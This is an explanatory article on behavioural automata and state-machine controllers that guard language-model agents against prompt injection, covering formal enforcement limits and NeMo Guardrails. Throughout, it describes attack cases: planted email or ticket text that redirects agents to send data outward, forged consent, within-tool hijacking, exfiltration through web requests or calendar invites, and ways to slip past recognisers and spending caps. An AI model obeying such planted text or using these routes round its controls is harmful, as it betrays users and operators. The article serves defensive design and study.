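# Behavioural automata as defences against hostile prompts: what state machines around language models can guarantee and where they fail

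## What is a behavioural automaton around a language model, and what is it meant to stop?

A behavioural automaton is a controller around a large language model. It tracks what has happened so far in a conversation or task, and uses that record to allow, refuse or redirect the model's next step. It consists of states and rules for moving between them, and in most designs ordinary program code applies the rules. It is meant to limit the damage when someone misleads the model. A misled model can still propose a harmful action, but the controller refuses any action that no rule permits at that point.

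"Behavioural automaton" is not a settled term. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a "behavioral firewall", *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) a "stateful policy engine", and *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) "state machines" that verify identity. Older work in computer security uses the term "security automata". Some of these systems are not strictly finite automata, because they also store data such as names and amounts. "Controller" is a safe general word for all of them.

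Most of the recent work concerns agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that fetch information (reading an email) or change something (making a bank transfer). The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments, for instance `send_email` with a recipient and a body. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for its next step. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. *ClawGuard* (2026), a proposal for a runtime defence, describes the loop formally and locates its weakness in the step where the harness adds the tool's result to the conversation history without any safety check. Any text a tool returns therefore reaches the model alongside the user's instructions.

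### Where the hostile text comes from

The most direct attacker is the user. Someone chatting with a company's support assistant may claim to be an administrator, invent an emergency or put a forbidden request inside a story until the model stops following its rules. In this case, the controller protects the company or its other customers from the user.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in data that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agent conversations, models a small case in which a user asks an agent to find an email and send a reminder about a meeting. Text planted in the email causes the agent to send a cancellation instead. *The LLMbda Calculus* attributes this failure to the use of a single conversation for both the untrusted emails and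 the commands to the tools.

The remaining attacker is another party's agent, which extracts information over several turns. Zhang and Yang simulated this with three agents. A data subject shares something sensitive with a data sender, and a data recipient then tries to get it out of the sender by email or chat. When Zhang and Yang let a language model improve the recipient's instructions over many rounds, the attacks moved from plain requests to impersonation and forged consent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of forged consent from the same line of work. Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis. Mark's ex-wife Emily sends a message posing as Mark and consenting to disclosure, then writes in her own name and refers to that consent.

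A defence against one of these attackers may not help against the others, and the published tests rarely cover all of them. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the request really comes from the user, and they leave the user's harmful requests to content moderation. Shim and colleagues treat the data recipient as the adversary and exclude prompt injection. In Dang's threat model, the attacker can write to the data the agent reads but has no access to the agent's instructions. A low failure figure from any of these papers therefore applies only to that paper's attacker.

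### Why checking one step at a time is not enough

A simple defence inspects each message or tool call separately and blocks those that look dangerous. This works when the harm is visible in a single step, such as a command to delete a database, but often the harm comes from a combination of steps. A support agent normally reads customer records and sends emails, but reading a record and then emailing it to a stranger is data theft. Emily's forgery has the same structure, since a message granting consent is ordinary and so is a request that follows it. To catch it, a controller must remember whether the consent came from Mark's own account.

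Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user asks it to send a refund to "the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs the tool `send_money`, so a plain list of allowed tools must permit `send_money` with any amount and any recipient. The right recipient and amount can't be fixed in advance because the agent learns them only by reading the transaction history. A tight rule therefore has to depend on the agent's earlier steps. It must require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow it to send money only to a sender, and only in an amount, that appeared in the list.

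Dang used 200 attacks to measure how far an attacker can exploit this gap. Each opened with three harmless, valid steps and ended in a malicious one. Aegis, a firewall that keeps some statistics on how often events occur but does not track the order of steps within a session, let 75% of the attacks execute. Because Dang built them to exploit this weakness, the result shows that the gap exists and is easy to exploit, but not how often attackers exploit it in practice.

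### A finite automaton, worked through

A finite automaton is about the simplest device that can remember the order of events. For the purpose of control it has four parts, which one can write as $(S, \Sigma, \delta, s_0)$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states. The current state is everything the automaton remembers about the past.
- $\Sigma$ is a finite set of events. An event is whatever the automaton reads as one symbol, such as a tool call, a message or a recognised user intent.
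- $\delta$ is the transition function. It takes the current state and an event and gives the next state.
- $s_0$ is the start state.

The automaton is deterministic if each event leads to at most one next state. The transition function $\delta$ is partial, meaning it has no value for some pairs of state and event, and the controller refuses the event in those cases. Textbook automata also have a set of accepting states, which determines whether a complete input is valid. A controller can't wait for the end of the input, because by then the email has been sent. It must decide after every event, and the partial transition function lets it do so.

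In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended that designers refuse access by default and list the cases where it is permitted. The same reasoning applies to agents. If designers list the permitted sequences, they don't have to foresee every attack, as they would if they listed the forbidden ones. They will forget some legitimate sequences, but users will complain about those.

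Take an example that Dang uses to motivate a learned automaton. A customer-service agent has the tools `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`, and normally uses them in that order. A table for a single ticket could look like this, with the current state on the left and the proposed call along the top:

| Current state | `read_ticket` | `write_summary` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Ticket read | refuse | refuse |
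| Ticket read | refuse | go to Summary written | refuse |
| Summary written | refuse | refuse | go to Email sent |
| Email sent | refuse | refuse | refuse |

An attacker might plant an instruction in the ticket telling the agent to skip the summary and email an outside address. The agent calls `read_ticket`, which the table permits, and the state becomes "Ticket read". The model then follows the planted instruction and proposes `send_email`. A filter that checks only this call might let it through, because the agent is allowed to use the tool and the address is well formed. The automaton blocks the call because the "Ticket read" row of the table refuses `send_email`, so it doesn't have to recognise the planted text as an attack.

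The attacker can get past the table by changing one detail. The planted text now tells the agent to write a summary of the customer's record and then email it to the outside address. The agent calls `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`, and the table accepts all three calls because its events are bare tool names, which don't distinguish an email to the customer from an email to the attacker. *ToolFence* (2026), a defence aimed at this problem, uses the term "within-tool hijacking" when an allowed tool receives an argument chosen by the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know the table. In Dang's system, the state doesn't change after a refusal, so an honest agent can correct a mistake. Under the same rule here, a hijacked agent whose email has just been refused could write a summary and try again.

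The usual repair is a guard, a condition that must hold before the automaton takes a transition. A guard on `send_email` might require that the recipient be the address from which the ticket came. This stops an outsider who has slipped text into somebody else's ticket. It does not stop an attacker who filed the ticket, because the attacker's address is then the correct one and the harm lies in what the email contains. The guard also has to remember addresses, and a finite set of states cannot hold them all because their number has no fixed limit. Tiffany and colleagues therefore let their controller store the results of earlier calls in variables and compare later arguments with them. Such comparisons are not enough to check an email's wording, so they leave that to a second language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

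### The reference monitor

The table protects nothing if the agent can act without consulting it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, addressed the same problem on machines where users with different security clearances ran their own programs side by side. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks whether a program's user has permission each time the program tries to reach data, devices or other programs. The report set three conditions for the mechanism that implements the monitor: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyse and test.

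In an agent, the language model takes the place of the untrusted program. The monitor naturally sits at the tool-call boundary, where software can intercept a proposed call before it takes effect. A transition table with a few lines of code around it can meet Anderson's conditions there. A language model acting as its own monitor has trouble with all of them, because an attacker can influence it through the text it reads, it may not notice that a check is due, and nobody can test it exhaustively.

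The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor corresponds to the principle that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls complete mediation, under which the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. For an agent, every action with an effect must pass through the controller. The experimental systems mostly assume this requirement is met. Tiffany and colleagues assume that nothing can bypass their interception of tool calls, and Dang leaves direct calls to outside services out of scope.

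Two gaps are easy to overlook. The first is a tool so general that a single call can do almost anything. In part of their evaluation, Tiffany and colleagues denied every agent a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, since it would have granted unlimited powers in a single permitted step. The second gap is plain text. At each step an agent either calls a tool or answers, and a monitor that watches only tool calls doesn't see a secret disclosed in an answer, as could happen in a support chat. Zhang and Yang's simulation avoids this problem because its agents communicate through email and messaging applications, so every message is a tool call.

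Even with complete mediation, a controller can only restrict what the agent does. If planted text persuades the agent to abandon its task, the agent proposes no forbidden call, so the controller has nothing to refuse.

### Comparing the designs

Three questions separate the designs from one another. Who recognises the event? Who holds the state? Who enforces the refusal?

When the event is a tool call, code can recognise it by the tool's name, but a language model usually has to decide whether a sentence such as "Mark told me it's fine" counts as consent. The state can be a variable in a program or whatever the model gathers from the conversation so far. To refuse a call, code can block it from being forwarded, or the model can decline to make it.

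One defence that Zhang and Yang's search produced leaves all three jobs to the model. It is a prompt that tells the agent to act as a strict state machine, with one state for an initial request and another for awaiting consent. Shim and colleagues point out that the procedure starts only when the model recognises a message as a request for information, so an attacker can try to disguise the request as something else. In their own system, code runs a check before every outgoing write or share, whether or not the model has noticed anything. A language model still judges whether the outgoing text reveals a protected record, but it works outside the agent's conversation, and code controls when it is called. So the answers can differ between parts of the same system, and they can't be inferred from the word "automaton".

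Five designs recur in the literature. A dialogue controller keeps a conversation on a prepared flow. Typically, a language model or classifier labels each message and code looks up the next state. A prompt-level state machine is a set of written instructions, and the model tracks the state and applies the rules itself. A learned automaton is built from recordings of an agent's normal behaviour, and code refuses any call that departs from them. With a per-task policy, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules for it, which code then enforces. With a hand-written policy, people state in advance which sequences they permit, and sometimes prove that the rules have the properties they want.

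Researchers judge all of these with a handful of measures, including the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. The Aegis firewall let through 75% of Dang's purpose-built sequences, but 12.8% of the attacks in a standard suite that Dang ran on the same kinds of structured workflow. The rate also depends on the model, since any controller looks good if the model ignores planted instructions. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this dependence on the model by assuming that the attacker already controls it, then checking whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

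The usual measure for secrets is the leak rate, which has two definitions. Zhang and Yang use the share of runs in which at least one sensitive item leaks. Shim and colleagues report both that figure and the share of individual items that leak. For example, if every run involves four secrets and one of them leaks, the leak rate is 100% by runs and 25% by items.

A controller that refuses everything scores zero on both attack success and leaks, so evaluations also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed with the defence switched on. Utility is meaningful only when compared with the same agent's score without a defence, because agents also fail on their own. On a set of 20 long office-type tasks, run with four different models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs under the policies of Tiffany and colleagues and 45 with no policy.

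## Which behaviours can an automaton enforce in principle?

Failure rates in published tests depend on the attacks and the model, but some limits on controllers hold for every attack and model because they follow from the information a controller has when it must decide. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits for ordinary programs, long before anyone connected a language model to tools. The results carry over because a controller can treat the model as a program that might do anything.

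### Safety properties

Schneider concluded in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a controller that knows only the run so far, and can only halt the program, can enforce safety properties and nothing more. Firewalls and reference monitors both work this way. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows in a finite stretch of the trace, the sequence of events in one run.

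The argument starts from what the controller doesn't know. It has no access to the other runs the program might have produced, so it must judge each run by itself. It doesn't know the future either, so it can't let a bad trace pass in the hope that later events will repair it, because the program might stop right there. If it has to reject a trace, it therefore has to reject every continuation of that trace as well. Finally, it must reject a bad run after finitely many events, since a rejection that never comes prevents nothing. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable traces and $\sigma$ any trace outside it. Then

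$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ events of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every bad run has a finite beginning that nothing afterwards can make good. This is the formal definition of a safety property.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, which has no transition for sending. Any trace that ends with the first message sent after a read is an unacceptable beginning. Schneider calls such a machine a security automaton. It works like the transition table for the customer-service agent, except that it may have infinitely many states.

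Controllers for agents usually refuse a call and let the model propose another, whereas Schneider's controller halts the program. This doesn't change the result, since Schneider points out that the same policies are enforceable if the controller may notify the program of the violation instead of halting it.

A controller can satisfy every safety property by refusing everything, so work on enforcement sets two requirements, which *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes as soundness and transparency. Soundness means that the controller always enforces the policy, and transparency means that it leaves well-behaved runs alone or, at most, replaces them with equivalent ones. Agent evaluations that measure utility are partly measuring transparency.

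### Finishing the task, and meeting deadlines

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent finishing its task. A controller that can only halt or refuse cannot enforce one. However long an agent has wasted time, it could still finish later, so no finite beginning of the trace establishes a violation. In Schneider's example, an automaton can restrict a seller to delivering the service once a customer has paid, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

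A step limit such as "The agent must answer within 20 tool calls" is a safety property, since a 21st call without an answer is a visible violation. But the controller enforces this rule by stopping the agent after 20 calls, which leaves the user without an answer.

A limit in seconds is worse, because the controller can stop the agent but can't stop the clock. Schneider noticed this exception, which shows that some safety properties are unenforceable too. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned it into a general condition by separating the events that a controller can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

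- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A controller can enforce this. It has to observe the failure and the clock, but the event that would break the rule is a login, which it can block.
- Delivery must follow every request within three units of time. A controller can't enforce this, because the event that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock.

The controller must be able to block the event that completes a violation. If a finite automaton describes the policy, a program can check this condition, but Basin and colleagues proved the problem PSPACE-complete, so the check may become very slow for large policies. They also proved that no program can decide the question in every case for policies written as context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures of any depth.

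An agent's controller can't stop a stranger from sending a hostile email, but it can block the tool calls that the model proposes after reading it, provided the controller sees them before the harness executes them. If it reads the calls from a log afterwards, it can only raise an alarm. Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, built a compiler for Linux security policies that catches this mistake. One of its policies stops an intruder from moving between machines. If a process reads a private login key, then connects to the port used for remote logins, and then tries to start another program, the controller kills it. The compiler accepts this policy because Linux can call the controller before the new program starts. It would reject the policy if Linux could call the controller only afterwards.

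### Holding actions back and inserting them

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied controllers with greater powers. An edit automaton can halt the program, but it can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action on the program's behalf. Its transition function returns a sequence of actions to execute along with the next state:

$$\delta : S \times \Sigma \to S \times \Sigma^*$$

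Here $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of events, including the empty one. The automaton allows an action by outputting it and suppresses an action by outputting the empty sequence. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of insertion from Android phones. An app must release the phone's media player before the system stops the app's current screen. If the app still holds the player when the screen is about to stop, the automaton outputs "release" followed by "stop".

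The extra powers matter for transactions that are acceptable only when complete. Suppose every bank transfer must have an entry in an audit log, and the agent writes the entry after making the transfer. A trace that ends with the transfer breaks the rule, but adding the entry satisfies it, so the rule is not a safety property. A controller that can only halt must either forbid all transfers or permit them and risk that the agent stops before writing the entry. An edit automaton can suppress the transfer, remember it, and output both actions once the agent proposes the log entry, so no transfer is made without one.

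Delaying an action only works if the harness can hold it back and the agent can go on without its result. A delayed transfer produces no confirmation number, so the agent can't include one in the log. Delaying a search is worse, because the agent needs the results to choose its next call and may never reach the event that would release the search. The controller could return an invented result, but the agent would then act on false information. Some actions, such as a purchase at a quoted price, also lose their value when delayed.

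Insertion is difficult for a different reason: the automaton must know the right action and its arguments. An edit automaton can therefore complete a fixed routine that takes no judgement, such as releasing a media player. It can't in general complete the agent's task, which may require judgement, as answering a customer's complaint does.

### Counting with finitely many states

A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, so it needs a separate state for every count it must distinguish. Suppose an agent may transfer money in whole dollars, up to a total of \$500. The automaton needs 501 states to track the running total, one for each whole number from 0 to 500. If its transition function is partial, it can refuse a transfer that would exceed the limit by having no transition for it, but a complete transition table needs one more state for refusals.

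No automaton can enforce the cap with fewer running-total states. If it represented two totals $a < b \le 500$ by the same state, it would have to accept a further transfer of $500 - a$ dollars from $a$, where it brings the total to exactly \$500, and refuse the same transfer from $b$, where it exceeds the cap. It can't do both from a single state. Every total therefore needs its own state, and counting in cents would take 50,001 of them.

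Without a cap, the number of states becomes infinite. An example is the rule that an agent's refunds to customers may never exceed the payments it has received. If payments are unlimited, the balance of payments minus refunds can be any whole number, and the argument about $a$ and $b$ applies to every pair of balances. A refund of $b$ dollars is acceptable from a balance of $b$ but not from any smaller one. The rule is still a safety property, and a security automaton with infinitely many states could enforce it, but a finite automaton can't.

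The usual remedy is to add registers, which are stored variables like those that Tiffany and colleagues use. Schneider writes automata in this form, with a guard on the left and an update on the right. The transfer cap then takes one line:

`transfer(amount) and amount > 0 and total + amount <= 500 → total := total + amount`

It is easy to forget to require that the amount be positive. If the tool accepts negative amounts, an attacker could enter a transfer of minus \$400 to lower the total and then spend that \$400 again.

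Registers can also hold names and addresses. In Galletta's language, a policy can store a value from one event and require a later event to contain it. Schneider doubted that finite memory would matter in practice, because real policies need only modest storage. That seems right for rules about caps and recipients, but it is less clear for rules about text. For example, a rule against repeating anything a customer has marked as confidential requires the controller to store all the marked text.

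Registers make the automaton harder to check exhaustively. A single 32-bit number can take about four billion values, so a program can't practically visit every state. Designers who want proofs about a transfer limit therefore use solvers that work with the inequality directly.

### Combining two policies

A real agent has to obey several rules at once. The standard way to combine two automata is the product construction, in which each state is a pair $(p, q)$ made up of one state from each automaton. An event $e$ moves both at the same time:

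$$\delta\big((p,q),e\big) = \big(\delta_1(p,e),\,\delta_2(q,e)\big)$$

This value exists only if both automata have a transition for $e$. The product therefore accepts a trace exactly when both original automata accept it.

The \$500 cap has 501 states, and a rule that the agent may not send emails after reading a customer record has two, so their product has $501 \times 2 = 1002$ states. Ten rules with two states each give up to $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations, and each further two-state rule doubles that maximum.

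At run time the controller can run the automata side by side instead of building the large table. It refuses an event if any of them refuses it, so ten two-state rules need only ten bits of memory. The large number of states matters when somebody wants to draw or verify the whole product. When the automata run side by side, none may change state until all of them have accepted the event. Otherwise the cap might count a transfer that another rule had refused.

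*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) used the product construction to control an agent in the computer game Minecraft. A language model helped to learn one automaton for a skill, such as mining diamonds, and another for a constraint, such as sleeping at night. The agent then followed the product of the two. It found a diamond and kept the constraint in all five trials. Two agents that wrote program code, Voyager and CodeAct, never managed both in the same trial, even with an added check that they should sleep at night. Five trials per method is a small sample, and nobody was attacking the agents, but the comparison illustrates the benefit of keeping a constraint active throughout a run.

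Two sensible policies can together prevent an agent from completing its task. Suppose one rule forbids emails until a manager has approved them, and another allows the agent to request approval only by email. The agent could work under either rule alone, but under both it can never send an email, because the request for approval is itself an email. The product of the two rules' automata is still safe, and a designer can find the dead end by searching it for states from which no permitted path completes the task.

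Edit automata are harder to combine, because one may change the conditions on which another depends. Riganelli and colleagues describe a second Android policy, under which an app that has started the media player must stop playback before the screen stops. An automaton enforces this policy by inserting the stop command if the app omits it. This automaton and the one that releases the player each work well alone. But when both react to the same event, one may release the player before the other tries to stop it. A released player doesn't accept the stop command, so the app fails with an error. Riganelli and colleagues therefore check the combined system in advance, using models of the app and of the player.

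### Secrets that influence an output

Many people would want no secret to influence any of a support agent's outputs, which is a stronger requirement than "never send the secret". A controller can't check this on one trace because it depends on how several runs compare.

Suppose an agent knows whether Mark is ill and has to book room A or room B. An agent that always books room A reveals nothing about Mark's health, and neither does one that always books room B. A controller that never blocks either of these agents must accept both rooms whether Mark is ill or well. A third agent books room A if Mark is ill and room B if he is well. Anyone who knows this can tell from the booking whether Mark is ill, yet the controller must accept every run of this agent.

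Schneider makes the same argument with two variables whose values may correlate across a program's possible runs. Whether information flows from one to the other in a given run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. A ban on such flow is therefore not a property of single traces, so it can't be a safety property, and giving the automaton more memory doesn't help enforce it.

In practice a controller can enforce a stricter rule that makes the leak impossible, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. If the agent can't send messages after reading the diagnosis, the diagnosis can't influence them. But the rule also blocks every harmless message after the read, which may make the agent useless for the work that required the diagnosis.

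### Four premises

For policies that an automaton can enforce, one can state the guarantee precisely. No harmful trace occurs, whatever text the model reads, if all of the following hold:

1. Complete mediation: every action with an effect passes through the controller before it takes effect.
2. Correct event recognition: the controller reads each action as the event it really is, with the right arguments.
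3. Intact state: nobody can alter the controller's rules or memory, and every transition follows the rules.
4. A policy that admits no harmful trace.

Suppose a harmful trace occurred. By complete mediation and correct recognition, the automaton read exactly that trace. Because its state was intact, it followed its transition function at every event, so it accepted the trace. This contradicts the fact that the policy accepts no harmful trace.

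None of the premises concerns the model's behaviour, which makes the approach attractive against prompt injection. The automaton holds a fully hijacked model to the same limits as a well-behaved one. But each premise can fail in ways that are easy to miss.

Mediation had a gap in the Minecraft trials. Chen and colleagues report that the check added to the code-writing agents took effect only when a piece of generated code finished and returned control, so code that was still running at nightfall kept running. A controller that checks an agent only between scripts would have the same gap.

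To recognise an action correctly, somebody must find all the ways of performing it. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and the definition of "send" must include them all. An agent without an email tool might still pass data to an outsider by requesting a web address that contains it, or by inviting the outsider to a calendar event with the data in the description. If the recogniser labels these calls "fetch page" and "create event", a ban on sending won't block them. The controller also can't enforce a rule about an event that it lacks the information to define. For example, the system of Chen and colleagues can express rules only about conditions that programmers have connected to the game, such as the time of day.

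An attacker can get around a limit that relies on the controller's state without writing to the controller's memory. Suppose an agent has transferred \$300 under the \$500 cap and proposes two transfers of \$200 at once. If the controller checks both before it updates the total, it approves both and the total reaches \$700. Galletta's correctness proof assumes that such updates are atomic, meaning that no other event can occur between the check and the update. Galletta also assumes that attackers don't try to evade known policies, for instance by splitting an attack across several processes when the controller tracks each process separately. A cap that resets with every new chat session has a similar weakness because an attacker can open more sessions.

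The premise about the policy is probably the hardest to establish, because it connects a formal object with what people consider harmful. The customer-service agent's table failed here because it listed only tool names, which allowed an email to the attacker. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee is exact only with respect to the automata they learned. If a learned constraint misrepresents the user's instruction, the product still enforces that constraint exactly.

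### When recognition sometimes fails

If a language model or classifier has to recognise the events, it will make mistakes, and the guarantee becomes a probability. Suppose the recogniser misses 2% of hostile messages and the attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. With 200 attempts it rises to about 98%. To keep the chance over 50 attempts below 1%, the recogniser would have to miss no more than about 0.02% of messages, a hundredfold improvement.

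The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. If the recogniser always gives the same answer to the same text, an attacker gains nothing by sending one message 50 times. An attacker who adapts can do much better than the formula suggests, because the 2% is an average over a set of test messages and the misses may be concentrated in a few kinds of message.

Suppose 5% of the test messages are requests disguised as fiction, and the recogniser misses 40% of these and catches everything else. Its average miss rate is still only 2%. An attacker who discovers the weakness and varies the stories has a 40% chance of evading the recogniser on each attempt, and about a 92% chance of evading it at least once in five attempts if the results are independent. Each refusal helps the attacker find the weakness by showing that a certain wording doesn't work. An attacker with a copy of the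 recogniser can test messages privately and send only one that succeeds.

This gives a practical reason to prefer halting over refusing, even though both enforce the same class of policies. If the controller ends the session and locks the account after the first hostile message it recognises, an attacker facing a 2% miss rate has a 2% chance of getting the first message through. If it allows three attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 6%. The benefit disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts, and halting also means that a false alarm ends an honest user's session.

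A missed event can also cause later errors, because the automaton's decisions depend on its state. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from sending emails after it has read a customer record. If the recogniser fails to detect the read, the automaton stays in its starting state, and the controller may then allow every later email even if it recognises each one correctly.

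## How does a dialogue controller decide which state a conversation is in?

A dialogue controller has to turn each user message into an event before it can consult its transition table. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that NVIDIA released in April 2023, is one example. It sits between the user and the language model, and developers use Colang, a small programming language that mixes English with Python, to specify how conversations should go.

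Colang has two basic elements. A canonical form is a short label for the meaning of a message, such as `ask for refund`. A flow is a sequence of these labels for the user and the bot, which may include branches and calls to ordinary program code. An online shop might handle refunds like this:

```
define user ask for refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Can I return this kettle?"

define user give order number
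  "It's 48213"
  "My order number is 77120"

define bot ask for order number
  "What is your order number?"

define flow refund
  user ask for refund
  bot ask for order number
  user give order number
  $eligible = execute check_order
  if $eligible
    bot confirm refund
  else
    bot refuse refund
```

The quoted sentences give examples for each of the user's labels and the exact wording of the bot's question. The function `check_order` looks up the order in the shop's database. In automata terms, the positions in the flow are states and the user's labels are events.

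### An ordinary message

Suppose a customer writes "The kettle leaks and I'd like to send it back", which matches none of the examples word for word. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describe how the toolkit handles such a turn:

1. If the developer has set up input checks, they can reject or alter the message.
2. The toolkit searches for the stored example sentences closest in meaning to the message and keeps up to five.
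3. It puts these examples into a prompt, together with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far, and asks a language model for the label. The model writes `ask for refund`.
4. The toolkit looks for a flow that expects this label, finds `refund`, and reads the next step from it, which is `ask for order number`.
5. This bot message has a fixed wording, so the toolkit uses it without calling the model again.
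6. Output checks can reject or alter the reply before the customer sees it.

The flow now waits for an order number. If the customer answers "48213, I think", the model labels the message `give order number`, code runs `check_order`, and the result determines the branch. As long as the conversation stays in the flow, no argument from the customer can make the toolkit skip the check.

### An off-topic message

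Suppose the customer opens with "Which party should I vote for?" The search returns the nearest examples even though none is close. The model doesn't have to choose a label from the developer's list, so it may write `ask about politics`, which isn't in any flow.

The automata described so far reject an event that has no transition. By default, NeMo Guardrails instead prompts the language model to choose the next step, with the most similar flows as examples. The model might write `bot decline to answer` or `bot recommend a party`. A further call to the model then generates the reply.

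NVIDIA's tutorial *Core Colang Concepts* shows this with a bot whose flow covers only greetings. "Hello!" matches the flow and takes one model call. "What is the capital of France?" doesn't match, so the model labels the question, chooses the next step and writes the answer in three separate calls. The bot would handle any other unlisted request the same way, including a harmful one.

NVIDIA lets developers override this default. The request for a model-chosen step is itself a Colang flow, with a lower priority than written flows. The shop could replace it with a flow that always declines, but its bot would then refuse to give the opening hours until somebody wrote a flow for them.

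### What code decides and what the model decides

| Stage | Code decides | A language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the message | which examples go into the prompt | the label |
| Choosing the next step | the step, if a written flow applies | the step, if none applies |
| Producing the reply | the wording, if the developer fixed it | the wording otherwise |

The second column is less reliable than it looks, because the choice of examples depends on a small neural network that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. In *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) consider the toolkit's effectiveness closely tied to this search. If the search returns poor examples, the language model has little to guide its choice of label.

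A wrong label sends the message into the wrong flow, and code then carries out that flow's steps. The harm depends on what the flow requires later. An attacker who gets an unrelated message labelled `ask for refund` gains nothing, because `check_order` still has to succeed. But if the developer had added a flow in which `user say manager approved` leads straight to `bot confirm refund`, one sentence that receives that label would be enough to get the refund confirmed. Even a perfect labeller wouldn't prevent this, because the customer may be lying about the manager. A label can safely steer a conversation, but code should check any fact on which a payment or disclosure depends.

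Even a correct label can lead to a wrong action if it comes at the wrong point in the conversation. A customer might open with "It's order 48213, please confirm the refund", and the model might label this `give order number`. No flow starts with that label, so the toolkit prompts the model for the next step and probably includes the `refund` flow as a similar example. The model could copy `bot confirm refund` from the end of that flow, and the bot would confirm a refund without running `check_order`. A strict automaton would reject the message because its start state has no transition for an order number.

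The attacker can also use text in an earlier turn to influence how the model labels a later one, because the prompt for each label contains the conversation so far. The labelling step is therefore open to prompt injection, and the guarantee for automata that recognise events correctly doesn't apply.

NVIDIA also offers a setting that takes the label of the closest example without asking a language model. This prevents invented labels and removes the prompt that an attacker could manipulate. But if the toolkit always accepts the closest example, even a question about elections gets one of the shop's labels and may enter the refund flow. An attacker can also still search for wording that the toolkit matches to the desired example.

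### Why the designers accepted this

Older chatbot-building systems, such as Rasa and Google's Dialogflow, have a finite list of user intents and a finite set of dialogue states, and choose each reply from a closed set. In *NeMo Guardrails*, the toolkit's designers, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), acknowledge that this gives tight control, but object that such bots are rigid and take a lot of human work to design and update. They consider flow charts and state machines poorly suited to the flexible conversations people expect from a language model.

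The main benefit of their approach is coverage. People can ask for a refund in many ways, and a model can recognise most of them from a handful of examples. It can also generate new flows based on those the developer wrote. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel bot has a flow for booking bus tickets, and the model generates a similar one when a user wants to book a flight.

These are good reasons if the aim is to help honest customers, since a customer who asks about flights is better served by a sensible guess than by a refusal. The same flexibility is a liability against an adversary, because it allows behaviour that nobody reviewed.

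The flows can also seem too rigid. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a model-based checker for tool calls, describes NeMo Guardrails as limited to scripted flows and unable to reason about an open-ended policy. A company with ten pages of refund rules would have to turn them into flows or let the model handle any cases the flows don't cover.

### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested the labelling on a public collection of banking queries. They defined a label and a simple flow for each of 77 intents, then ran 231 test messages, three per intent. The table gives the percentage of correct labels and next steps when the toolkit could use all the available examples. Some models paraphrased the labels, so the second figure in each pair also includes labels close enough in meaning to a listed one.

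| Model | Correct label (exact / similar) | Correct next step (exact / similar) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77 / 82 | 83 / 84 |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70 / 76 | 75 / 78 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38 / 73 | 45 / 73 |

The best model mislabelled 18% of the messages. Some of these errors did no damage, since the next step was right more often than the label. This was probably because the model could still choose the expected step after writing a label that matched no flow. Under exact matching, text-davinci-003 labelled 65% of the messages correctly with three stored examples per intent, but only 50% with one.

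These models are long out of date, and current ones would probably do better. The test also measured ordinary confusion among many fine-grained intents, with nobody trying to mislead the model, so the 18% is not an attack success rate, and deliberate attacks could succeed more often than that.

The paper's security figures come from a separate test of the input and output checks, on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. Without the checks, text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93%. With both checks, these figures rose to 97% and about 99%, but 5% and 2% of the helpful prompts were also blocked. Each check prompts a language model with a yes-or-no question about one message or reply, without using the state of the conversation, so the result can't be credited to the dialogue flows. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for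 safety, and they put the cost and delay of its three-call process at about three times those of a plain model call.

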